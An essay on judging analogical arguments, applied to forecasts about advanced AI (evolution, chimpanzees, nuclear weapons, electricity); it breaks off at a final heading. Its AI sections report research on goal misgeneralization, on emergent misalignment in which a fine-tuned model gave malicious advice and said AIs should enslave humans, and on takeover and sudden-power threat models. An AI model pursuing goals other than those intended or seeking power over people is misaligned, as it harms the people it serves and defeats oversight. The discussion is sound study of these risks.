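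Mill thought that similarities could justify a probability when people know both cases well. He reasoned that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in another. But there is no fixed way to count properties, and the people who list them tend to want a particular answer. Someone who wants a higher figure can turn one similarity into three by splitting "orbits the sun" into "orbits the sun", "moves in an ellipse" and "goes round in the same direction as the Earth".

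Many similarities are irrelevant to an analogy's conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", for swans, behaves logically like "has the same length as", for lines. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one, which seems slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too, and asked for an experiment. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal, but they had always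 occurred together, which was a fairly good reason for his prediction.

### Relations and attributes

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) argues that analogies depend on shared relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Electrons in a wire look nothing like passengers in a crowded subway tunnel, but a resistor reduces the flow of electrons much as a narrow gate reduces the flow of passengers. In her theory, people prefer comparisons in which many relations match and higher-order relations, such as causation, connect them.

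This advice is useful for dismissing comparisons that rest on appearance or a shared word, but a large system of matching relations can still support the wrong conclusion. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and that simple life might therefore exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, like Antarctica, but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Ranking analogies by shared structure would therefore favour life on Mars now over life there in the past. But the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold. Because cold makes life less likely, the argument for life on Mars today is weaker, even though present-day Mars is more like Antarctica.

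### Two conditions for a good analogy

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from the source case rather than its resemblance to the target, and sets two conditions. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the predicted feature. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference that would break it.

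The conditions are easiest to apply in mathematics, where the connection is a proof. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. A rectangle with sides a and b has the area

ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)².

The perimeter of a rectangle with sides a and b fixes a + b. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the area is largest when a = b. To test the analogy, one looks for a counterpart to that step for boxes. The faces of a box with sides a, b and c have areas ab, bc and ca. The surface area fixes their sum, and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the guess that a cube has the largest volume is right. Boxes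 differ from rectangles in many ways, but none of the differences affects that step.

In the slavery example, the connection is historical. Citizens' movements succeeded partly by persuading legislatures to outlaw slavery in the territory they governed. One country could do this while others kept their slaves, but a country that gives up its army while its neighbours keep theirs may be invaded. This difference affects how the movements succeeded, so it weakens the analogy far more than a long list of differences in the age or geography of the two institutions. A defender of the analogy would have to describe another route, such as a treaty under which all countries disarm together, and such a treaty would need a different source case.

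If an argument meets both conditions, its conclusion is worth investigating, but Bartha does not claim that this shows how probable the conclusion is. The conditions may also be too easy to meet, because a forecaster who knows very little about the target case won't know of any difference that breaks the connection.

### Local facts instead of a general rule

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton doubts that anyone will find a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones. In his view, each good inference gets its justification from a particular fact about both cases, and researchers have to investigate the cases to establish that fact.

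His best example is Galileo's argument that the moon has mountains. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and grow until they joined it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sun in the same way while the plains below are still dark. Galileo also worked out the mountains' height, using the fact that some of the points appeared more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the sunlight. If the moon's radius is 1,000 miles, a ray that grazes the surface and travels another 100 miles ends up √(1,000² + 100²) − 1,000, or about 5, miles above it, compared with Galileo's figure of 4 miles for the tallest mountain.

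Norton observes that the resemblance between the Earth and the moon contributes very little to this argument, although it looks like a textbook analogy. Galileo could equally well have mentioned a head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose is lit before the rest of it. He needed the fact that the patterns on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and the rest of his argument is geometry.

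Without such a fact, an impressive analogy can fail. Sound waves travel through air, and ocean waves through water. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light behaves like a wave, and concluded that it must also travel through a medium, which they called the ether. This argument met Hesse's causal requirement, since the medium does carry the wave in the known cases, but physicists later abandoned the ether. Norton adds that a warning against weak analogies would not have helped the nineteenth-century physicists, because this one did not look weak at the time.

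Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal scheme. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relying on local facts works well only when people can easily tell what the two cases have in common, as Galileo could with shadows. Forecasters of advanced AI are often still trying to find out whether a common pattern exists, and Norton's approach gives them little help with judging the analogy in the meantime. It does suggest that an hour spent learning how the target case works will usually improve the forecast more than an hour spent listing more similarities.

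### Arguments that are stronger than they look

Suppose a start-up has 1,000 users, and its founder expects the number to double every month for three years. An investor tells him the old riddle about a pond where the water lilies double every day until they cover it. The investor's linking principle is that anything that keeps doubling will exceed any fixed limit. This is a matter of arithmetic, so the founder can't rebut it by replying that customers are not lilies or that the pond is imaginary. After 23 months the start-up would have 1,000 × 2²³ users, or about 8.4 billion, which is roughly the population of the world.

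The pond is only an illustration here. If the linking principle is known independently, the argument is simply:

1. Everything with these features has the predicted feature.
2. The target case has these features.
3. So the target case has the predicted feature.

The argument no longer mentions the source case, so objecting to that case cannot refute it. A critic has to deny that the target case has the features or show that the principle is false. Calling such an argument "just an analogy" makes it sound much weaker than it is.

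Philosophers disagree about how often analogies are arguments of this kind. Bruce Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, defends this reading for moral and legal analogies. In his account, two people agree about one case, and the most plausible reason for their judgment is a principle that also covers a second case. To be consistent, they must judge the second case the same way. His main example comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a dying violinist, who will need them for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. If the reason is that nobody has to keep another person alive unless they have done something to take on that duty, then a woman who is pregnant from rape may have an abortion.

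Once the principle is settled, more examples do not make this kind of argument stronger, but they can show that the principle is badly stated. The philosopher John Martin Fischer imagined that you are staying alone in a remote cabin when a starving stranger knocks at the door. You did nothing to take on a duty to him either, but most people think you should let him in. Waller responds with a narrower principle that fits both cases, which is that nobody has to let another person use their *body* unless they have taken on that duty.

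Govier had argued in 1989 that adding a universal principle changes the original argument too much. She said that the principle makes the statements about the source case redundant and is often more doubtful than the conclusion. She also thought that people often know particular cases better than the rules that cover them. Govier replied to Waller in *Should a priori analogies be regarded as deductive arguments?* (2002), arguing that if critics have to think hard to find the principle, it cannot have been part of the author's argument. She held that it is part of the critics' reconstruction, which may be wrong. Guarini (2004) proposed a reconstruction that does not require the conclusion to follow with certainty, and Bermejo-Luque (2014) objected that Waller's scheme, as a later defender presented it, condemns many good arguments.

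Govier and Waller were debating moral and legal analogies, in which the source case can be imaginary. They agreed that predictions are different and depend on facts about the source case. But Govier's warning about doubtful principles applies to predictions too. She quotes the logician Stephen Barker's point that a conclusion about one case is more probable than a generalization that implies it. If "organized citizens can abolish every institution of this kind" implies that they can abolish war, the claim about war must be at least as probable as the generalization. A critic who finds one such institution that survived a century of protest has refuted the generalization but not the prediction. So it is fairer to include "usually" or "often" in the linking principle, unless the forecaster made the stronger claim.

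Some arguments also need the source case even though the principle is known. The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell gave the example of a used-car buyer who knows that a car's value depends on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, but doesn't know what any particular car is worth. If a car that matches the buyer's on all six points sold yesterday for $8,000, then the buyer's car is worth $8,000 too. The rule alone doesn't give that figure, so the estimate would be wrong if yesterday's price were wrong.

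### Arguments that rest on a single case

The opposite mistake is to treat an argument as strong when only its source case supports the linking principle. Such an argument generalizes from one data point, and vivid details about that case do not make it stronger.

One data point is sometimes enough to make a prediction. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one sample of a pure compound can predict the melting point of the next, because chemists already know that samples of a pure compound behave alike. Nobody has comparable knowledge about industries, arms races or new technologies, which vary widely.

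A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much one counterexample weakens a conclusion drawn from a single case. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how often a pattern holds and initially treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the pattern has held in s of n cases, the probability that it will hold in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After one success in one case, that is 2/3, or 67%. One counterexample then lowers it to 2/4, or 50%, the same as before the forecaster had seen any cases. After ten successes in ten cases, the probability is 11/12, or 92%, and one counterexample lowers it only to 11/13, or 85%.

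So when the linking principle rests on one case, it makes sense to attack that case. If historians showed that economic changes ended slavery and citizens' movements had little to do with it, the argument about war would lose its only support. The same discovery would weaken the argument much less if campaigners could name ten other institutions that such movements had abolished.

### Adding analogies together

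Forecasters often offer several analogies for one prediction. How much the extra ones add depends on whether they are independent.

Suppose a school is thinking of buying an AI mathematics tutor, and a forecaster puts the chance that it will noticeably improve exam results at 20%. She then learns that an older tutoring program improved results elsewhere. She judges that this success is three times as likely if the new tutor works as it is if the new tutor doesn't. The number 3 is the *likelihood ratio*. To use it, she converts the probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the tutor will not work, multiplies the odds by 3, and converts them back:

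0.20/0.80 = 0.25, 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75/1.75 ≈ 43%.

If she has three such analogies and they are independent, she can multiply the odds by 3 three times, which gives odds of 0.25 × 27 = 6.75 and a probability of 87%. Independent here means that if she already knew whether the new tutor works, learning the result in one source case would not change her estimate of the results in the others.

But suppose the three source cases are a human tutor, a language app and a flight simulator, and each is relevant only as an example of the principle that immediate feedback helps people learn. If the first example persuades the forecaster that the principle is true, she learns nothing new from the other two, and the probability stays at 43%. She still doubts whether feedback from the tutor in her forecast will be good enough to improve exam results, and a flight simulator is no evidence about that.

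| Analogies | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| One | 0.75 | 43% |
| Three independent | 6.75 | 87% |
| Three that share one principle, which the first establishes | 0.75 | 43% |

Even so, a third example often seems to add something. David Botting (2018), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, considers this a good argument against treating analogies as deductions from a principle. But uncertainty about the principle can easily explain the extra force. Suppose the forecaster thinks the principle has a one-in-three chance of being true, and that the tutor has a 43% chance of working if it is true and about a 9% chance if it isn't. That again gives 20% overall. Suppose also that each example is three times as likely if the principle is true as if it is false, and that the examples are independent evidence for it. One example raises the chance that the tutor will work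 to 29%, two raise it to 37% and three to 40%. Even a hundred would not raise it above 43%, because the examples can at most make her certain of the principle.

When several analogies support one claim, it is worth checking whether they share a principle before multiplying the numbers. If they do, further effort should go into determining whether that principle applies to the target case.

These calculations also assume that the forecaster is learning about the source cases for the first time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually know the facts about the source case already, which makes it difficult to treat an analogy as evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way. If the forecaster had the older tutoring program in mind when she chose 20%, multiplying the odds by 3 would count it twice. It may be better to use familiar analogies when choosing the starting probability,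 and to use likelihood ratios only for things learned afterwards.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky later named his worry about rival reference classes "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its own source cases and insists that the future will resemble them. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* reprints a passage in which Yudkowsky mentions people who argue about AI from biological evolution, from Moore's law and, in Hanson's case, from the farming and industrial revolutions.

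The game proves little because each player has chosen his examples. Suppose a question has 40 plausible source cases, half pointing each way. Three cases drawn at random would all support the advocate's conclusion only about 12% of the time, so such a draw would be mildly surprising. But an advocate who goes through all 40 will certainly find three that do. If he could have found them whether or not his conclusion was true, his list has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The split among all 40 cases would be informative, so someone arguing from past cases should list every case that fits his description, including those that went the other way.

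Yudkowsky proposed discussing particular scenarios instead of arguing about what AI resembles. He said he could talk productively with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, even though they disagreed about one kind of AI design, because they would suppose that somebody did a certain thing and then try to work out what would happen. This makes the disagreement more specific. But each step in the scenario also needs support, and participants who have never seen anything like the scenario may disagree about the steps just as stubbornly.

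Hanson denied believing in one true analogy, but as a rule he preferred categories with a record of use, in this case those of growth economics. He treated his past cases as only weak evidence. Over the last few million years, he wrote, dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone, but overall growth has suddenly and lastingly accelerated only three times. So one new factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign its own mind, probably won't cause another acceleration unless there is reason to think it is unusually powerful. If there were 60 such factors, three accelerations would suggest a starting probability of about 5% that a new one would cause another.

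Hanson's rule prevents people from inventing a category in the middle of an argument, but it doesn't determine which research community they should trust. Hanson acknowledged that Yudkowsky saw a change in the "basic" structure of the process that makes improvements, and that their disagreement was over what counts as basic. The 5% figure has a similar weakness, because it would be 10% if someone counted only 30 factors.

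Some forecasters distinguish a reference class from an analogy by how easily an opponent can counter it with a different comparison, a exchange known as "reference class tennis". Past software projects are a reference class for the next one, since few people would dispute the comparison. When informed people immediately suggest incompatible classes, none of those classes deserves much weight, and it is probably better to say which features of the target case would make each comparison apt.

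### Which comparisons come to mind

Even an impartial person can only use the source cases he thinks of. In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked college students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the surrounding healthy tissue, and weak rays would not harm the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had just read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once, because no single road is safe for the whole army.

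Holyoak's *Analogy* reports that about 10% of students found this solution without the story and about 20% after reading it. When the experimenters hinted that one of the stories might help, the figure rose to about 75%. Most students could use the analogy but did not notice it without the hint.

Students notice an analogy much more easily when it is about the same subject as the problem. In a 1987 experiment by Mark Keane, participants read a story one to three days before they saw the tumour problem. Of those who read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88% recalled the story, compared with only 12% of those who read about the general. Once Keane reminded them of the story, about 86% solved the problem, whichever story they had read.

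Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, found that the stories people remember most easily are often not the ones they consider the best comparisons. Participants read a set of stories and later read new ones, noting which of the old stories came to mind. Similar characters and objects brought back old stories more reliably than similar plots did. But when the same people judged which pairs supported sound inferences, they favoured those with similar plots. A forecaster thinking about AI may likewise recall other computer technologies first, even if the best source case has nothing to do with computers.

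Irrelevant details can also affect a decision without anyone noticing. In *Seeing the Past in the Present*, Thomas Gilovich (1981) gave politics students a description of an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a smaller neighbour. One version contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees in boxcars. In another, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War, and the refugees fled in small boats. Students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention. Yet the two groups did not differ in how closely they thought the crisis resembled either war, so asking them which analogy they were using would not have revealed the influence.

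The evidence about single metaphors is weaker. *Metaphors We Think With* (Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, 2011) described crime in an imaginary city as either a beast or a virus. Readers were more likely to recommend stricter law enforcement after the "beast" version and social reform after the "virus" version. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version with neither metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then revised the answer options and found an effect in new experiments. If one word does influence people's opinions about policy, the effect seems to depend on how experimenters ask the question.

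In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) tested a method that makes people write their comparisons down. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely outcome of each from a list. Experts who used only their judgment were right about a third of the time, little better than chance. Others had to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and say which of the listed outcomes it matched. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast. These forecasts were right just under half the time, and more often when the expert had thought of at least two conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so the method may not explain all of their accuracy. The method also requires similar conflicts whose outcomes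 are already known.

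## Checking four common comparisons for AI

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people treat analogies about the dangers of AI as models, though nobody has built such models. He had collected ten of these analogies, which compared AI to a superior alien species, an engineered virus or a spell whose casters don't know what they are summoning. He argued that they give listeners a detailed picture of how future AI systems will behave but establish almost nothing about real ones.

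Barnett also thought people pick the comparisons that suit them. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of AI, had passed on the idea that training an AI is like raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and still tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever, which usually stays friendly as an adult.

Some readers replied that an analogy may be useful for one narrow point, and that critics should judge it on that point alone. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field with a shaken string without implying that the two are alike in other ways. Similarly, the chimpanzee disproves the claim that a kind upbringing always produces a safe adult, since one counterexample is enough. Barnett accepted this, but he objected to using the chimpanzee to suggest that a dangerous AI is *likely*, because he saw no reason to prefer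 it to the gentle retriever for that purpose.

Other readers pointed out that Barnett's own forecast, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", makes people think of children. He answered that he had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument. But he had also called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and deciding what continues a trend also requires judging which things are alike. His advice to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself is good where such arguments exist.

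Barnett's ten analogies are a small sample. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) lists 55, including a brain, a demon, electricity, a pollutant and a blurry JPEG of the web. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right when a metaphor is used as a label, but too lenient when it is used in an argument. In one of his examples, artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that keep compressed copies of the pictures they were trained on. Their opponents replied that the programs keep no such copies. If the opponents are right, the artists' comparison fails for a factual reason.

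Four comparisons are especially common in forecasts about advanced AI, and each depends on a linking principle that people can at least partly check against existing AI systems.

### Human evolution and the goals of AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare the training of AI with natural selection. Selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it produced people who care about sweet food and sex, and who later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that an AI trained to be helpful will likewise end up wanting something else, and that this may become obvious only when the AI is powerful enough to get what it wants.

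The linking principle is that when a process selects minds by their results, the minds acquire goals that merely went along with those results during selection. When people had to gather their food, a taste for sugar went along with getting enough calories. The two stopped going together once shops sold cheap sugar and calorie-free sweeteners.

Researchers have produced small examples of this in AI systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles, but its training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", because both had earned the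 same reward.

A language model can also learn more than its trainers meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when users in the training data asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, so what the model learned from the code depended on the context. This supports the principle, but it also suggests that trainers who understand the effect can sometimes prevent it.

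Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison matches up the wrong things. Each person's brain starts learning afresh in the modern world, so in Pope's terms ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs. People who use the comparison tend to describe humans as one system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. A child who likes ice cream has eaten it and found it rewarding. The equivalent AI would want something because its developers rewarded it for getting that very thing, which is a much less mysterious failure.

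Evolution also had far less control over the brain than training has over an AI. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits per letter. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, more than 16,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genes cannot set each connection separately. They specify roughly how the brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. Training an AI, by contrast, repeatedly and directly adjusts the strength of all its connections in response to what it has just done.

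Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, also thinks that evolution is a poor comparison for training. In his view, the genome is more like the code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning is more like training. He finds this much less reassuring than Pope does. Children usually grow up caring about other people partly because they are born with social drives, but an AI has such drives only if somebody works out how to build them in. Without them, good parenting would not make an AI care about people, just as it would not make a crocodile care about them. However, Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn from rewards as brains do. Today's language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is unlike both evolution and childhood.

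Defenders of the evolution comparison can accept most of Pope's objection. Their principle is only that good results in training are compatible with many different goals, and the program that ran past the coin is an example of this that involves no genome. But if that program is the evidence, evolution adds little support for the principle. It serves as an illustration, like the pond of water lilies, so Pope's objection to it does not damage the principle.

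The comparison with evolution helps show that good behaviour in training doesn't prove that an AI has the goals its developers intended. It is much less useful for estimating how often training goes wrong, or how badly, because developers can choose a goal, test for unwanted motives and correct them before release, and natural selection did none of these things. Langosco and colleagues found that their program did better when the coin was somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels. But the developers had to know which alternative goal to rule out, and with a language model they may not.

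### Chimpanzees, humans and sudden power

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet there are about eight billion humans, while the few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees survive largely because humans let them. Some forecasters, including Yudkowsky, infer that a fairly modest improvement could also take AI from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful. Their argument relies on the principle that once a mind passes a certain threshold, small further gains in ability bring very large gains in power.

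Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated this comparison with Yudkowsky in a long written conversation in late 2021. Ngo said he had found the argument fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He now thought part of the human leap came from a sharp cultural shift, when people began to pass on knowledge so that each generation could build on what the last had learned. He thought an AI in training would not go through this shift, because AI systems learn from a culture that already exists.

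The timing supports him. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so they spent about 96% of that time as foragers. If better brains had been sufficient, humans should have become powerful much sooner. But culture was not sufficient either. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees learned some signs and tricks but never took part in human culture. Most likely, a modest change in brains made cumulative culture possible, and culture then took a very long time to produce most of our power.

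Yudkowsky answered that AI will lack some of the causes of the human leap but will have others of its own. Human brains cannot grow to ten times their size or connect directly with one another, whereas a company can run more and more of an AI. He compared this to communication between humans, "but squared". Ngo replied that it was difficult at the time to improve a neural network's answers by giving it more computing power after training. Yudkowsky thought this would change, because engineers will want to replace designs that cannot use extra computing power.

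Yudkowsky was right on that point. Since 2024, AI companies have sold "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and generally do better on hard problems when they can work longer. But developers made this change gradually and in public, and it did not by itself give any AI system an increase in power comparable to the one from chimpanzees to humans.

Yudkowsky also said more generally that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine smooth progress when they don't know the details. Culture may have been peculiar to human history, but he thought this implied that the history of AI would have its own peculiar thresholds rather than none.

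A threshold can arise when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will finish the job 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it will finish about 60% of the time. An employer who looks only at whether jobs get finished will see the system go from nearly useless to fairly useful, although its accuracy on each step rose by less than a fifth.

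Researchers have reported that larger language models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) found that many of these jumps disappear when testers give partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong. This is evidence against sudden changes inside the models, but weaker evidence against sudden changes in what they can accomplish, because a partly correct answer is often no use to customers.

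Ngo also answered the general lesson by arguing that humans will fill in the gaps until AI can do everything, so removing any one weakness will make only a limited difference. If an AI can do nine of ten steps, a person will do the tenth. When the AI learns that step too, it will save some wages but not suddenly transform the world. Our ancestors had no such helpers. Ngo suggested that humans would have developed more gradually if there had been another intelligent species to learn culture from.

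This seems to be the best objection to the comparison, and Yudkowsky partly agreed with it. He gave a similar reason for expecting AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Until then, he expected businesses to add AI to mostly human industries, take the profit and not attempt anything more ambitious. He and Ngo therefore agreed that humans would smooth the early stages, but disagreed about whether the smoothing would last. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't help answer that question, because chimpanzees never had an economy that humans could bypass.

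The two also disagreed about how capable AI would become before it had general intelligence. Ngo expected such systems to do research better than people of low ability, and thought it would be odd if they then stopped improving just before they matched good scientists. Yudkowsky suspected that they would stall below even the less able people. But he admitted that the range of ability from ordinary to brilliant had turned out somewhat wider than he once thought, since the Alpha series of Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

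Since then, the progress of language models in mathematics and programming has looked more like Ngo's picture, because the models became useful to experts well before they could replace them. Yudkowsky could reply that the threshold is still ahead. Anyone who uses the chimpanzee comparison should therefore say which ability is supposed to be the threshold, because otherwise no amount of gradual progress could count against the comparison.

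Used carefully, the comparison shows that a small difference between minds can have enormous consequences, and that forecasters should not assume power rises in proportion to brain size or test scores. It doesn't show where a threshold lies or how quickly an AI would cross it, though humans took hundreds of thousands of years.

### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars use the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, used terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" to search journal databases, preprints and the web for works in English that mention both subjects. She read the titles, abstracts and introductions of the results and checked the reference lists of the works she chose. She kept 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI,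 examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations.

She sorted them by the problem they address:

| Problem | Typical nuclear source case |
|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Physicists' attempts at secrecy, plans of the 1940s for international control |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, the Cold War arms race |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency, arms control treaties |
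| Safety rules within a country | Licensing of nuclear power stations, liability for accidents |

"The nuclear analogy" is several analogies, and an objection to one may not affect the others. For example, most of the scholars think it is wrong to call all AI development an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a particular weapon. That objection does not apply to the proposal that AI companies report accidents as nuclear power stations do.

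Some people use the comparison to forecast that governments can limit who builds dangerous AI by controlling advanced chips, much as they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. The linking principle is that governments can contain a technology if it requires a physical input that is hard to make and hard to hide.

Advanced chips fit the first half of this well because they are tangible and only a few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues (2024), as cited by Hatz, argue that this gives governments leverage over AI that they don't have through data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. But they also list two differences between chips and uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once developers have trained an AI system, someone can steal or publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

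The second difference weakens the comparison more. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a system and eight to run a copy of it. A group with 1,000 chips has a hundredth of the chips it needs for training, so controls on chips work as intended. But if the group obtains the weights, it can run 125 copies at once. A stolen bomb design is far less useful, because every bomb still needs its own plutonium.

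Defenders of chip controls can partly answer this by citing Baker (2023), who thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty of checking an AI treaty to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons, if they focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. This would help inspectors detect chips but wouldn't prevent the theft of weights, so the comparison supports chip controls only if the companies that train the systems also have good security.

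Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the comparison do not rely on a close similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. She describes three such uses: scholars borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, learn from failed policies, and point to bold past proposals to show that governments can take such ideas seriously. She argues that a difference may even help with the second, since scholars also learn something when they discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

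This holds better for some uses than for others. Between 1944 and 1951, officials seriously discussed bold proposals to hand control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. These discussions show that governments have considered giving up a decisive weapon, which would be true even if AI had nothing in common with uranium.

Borrowed concepts can be useful because they don't quite fit. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted "mutual assured destruction", under which neither superpower attacks because the other would retaliate, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which no country races for dominance because its rivals would sabotage its data centres. The nuclear threat deters a country from using a weapon, and a missile launch is hard to miss. Because the AI threat is supposed to deter a country from building something, rivals would have to notice the project in time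 and agree on what counts as going too far.

Lessons from a past failure depend more on its similarity to the present case than Hatz's summary suggests. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This follows only if countries that are behind in AI see their position much as the Soviet Union saw its own. They probably would, but the reason is a general principle about how rivals respond to unequal agreements, which researchers could also test on non-nuclear treaties.

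The same goes for the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that an AI project could not count on staying far enough ahead to leave its safety research until the end. He points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the secret American laboratory at Los Alamos. His argument assumes only that AI secrets leak about as easily as atomic ones did, which seems a safe assumption since people can copy software in seconds.

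Hatz's selection of the 43 works limits what her finding can show. Scholars who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to study a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it, so the review was unlikely to find that most scholars consider it worthless. The review shows what scholars use the comparison for, which is useful, but not how often it leads to good advice. Nobody can measure that yet, because governments have adopted few of the proposals.

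The nuclear comparison can help with questions about governments, such as what makes a treaty acceptable to a rival or what inspectors need to see. It can't help much in judging whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, although people often use it to suggest that it is. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Several scholars in Hatz's review cite the lack of such agreement about AI as a reason nuclear institutions may not transfer.

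### Electricity and slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the comparison with a separate species or a superintelligent being. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will determine how fast AI changes the world, not that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as a "normal" technology too. Narayanan writes in slides of the same title, which summarize the argument, that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

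The comparison with electricity usually draws on the history of American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and new work habits.

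The linking principle is that a general-purpose technology delivers its benefits only when organizations rebuild themselves around it, and that this takes decades however good the technology is. There is plenty of historical evidence for the first claim. The second is more doubtful for AI, because AI might help with the rebuilding in ways that earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, could not. An AI good enough at office work might plan the reorganization, write the software and train the staff.

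*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related objection. It argues that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is hard to see where they would move if machines took over that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a shortage of clever people is not the only thing that keeps companies from reorganizing. Laws, contracts, safety checks and the need to win people's trust also slow them down, and better AI does not necessarily speed these up. How much each cause contributes to the delay is an open question, and we can't settle it by looking at electricity, which never removed the shortage of clever people.

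### What firms report

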